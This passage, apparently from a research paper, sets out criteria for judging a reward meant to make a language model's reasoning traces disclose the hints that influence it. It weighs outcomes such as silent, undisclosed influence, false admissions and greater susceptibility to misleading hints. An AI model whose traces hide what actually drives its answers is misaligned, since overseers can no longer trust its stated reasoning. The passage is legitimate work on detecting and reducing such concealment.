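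The contribution reward would be most clearly supported if, in every run and on unfamiliar hints, it led to more disclosure and less silent influence than training on R alone, with no rise in false admissions. If causal importance rises while disclosure stays flat or falls, the reward has made the model depend more on its traces without making them more honest. If disclosure and silent influence both rise, as may have happened with CRoS, the traces are more open but the model is easier to mislead. A rise in causal importance doesn't support the reward if direct accuracy has fallen.
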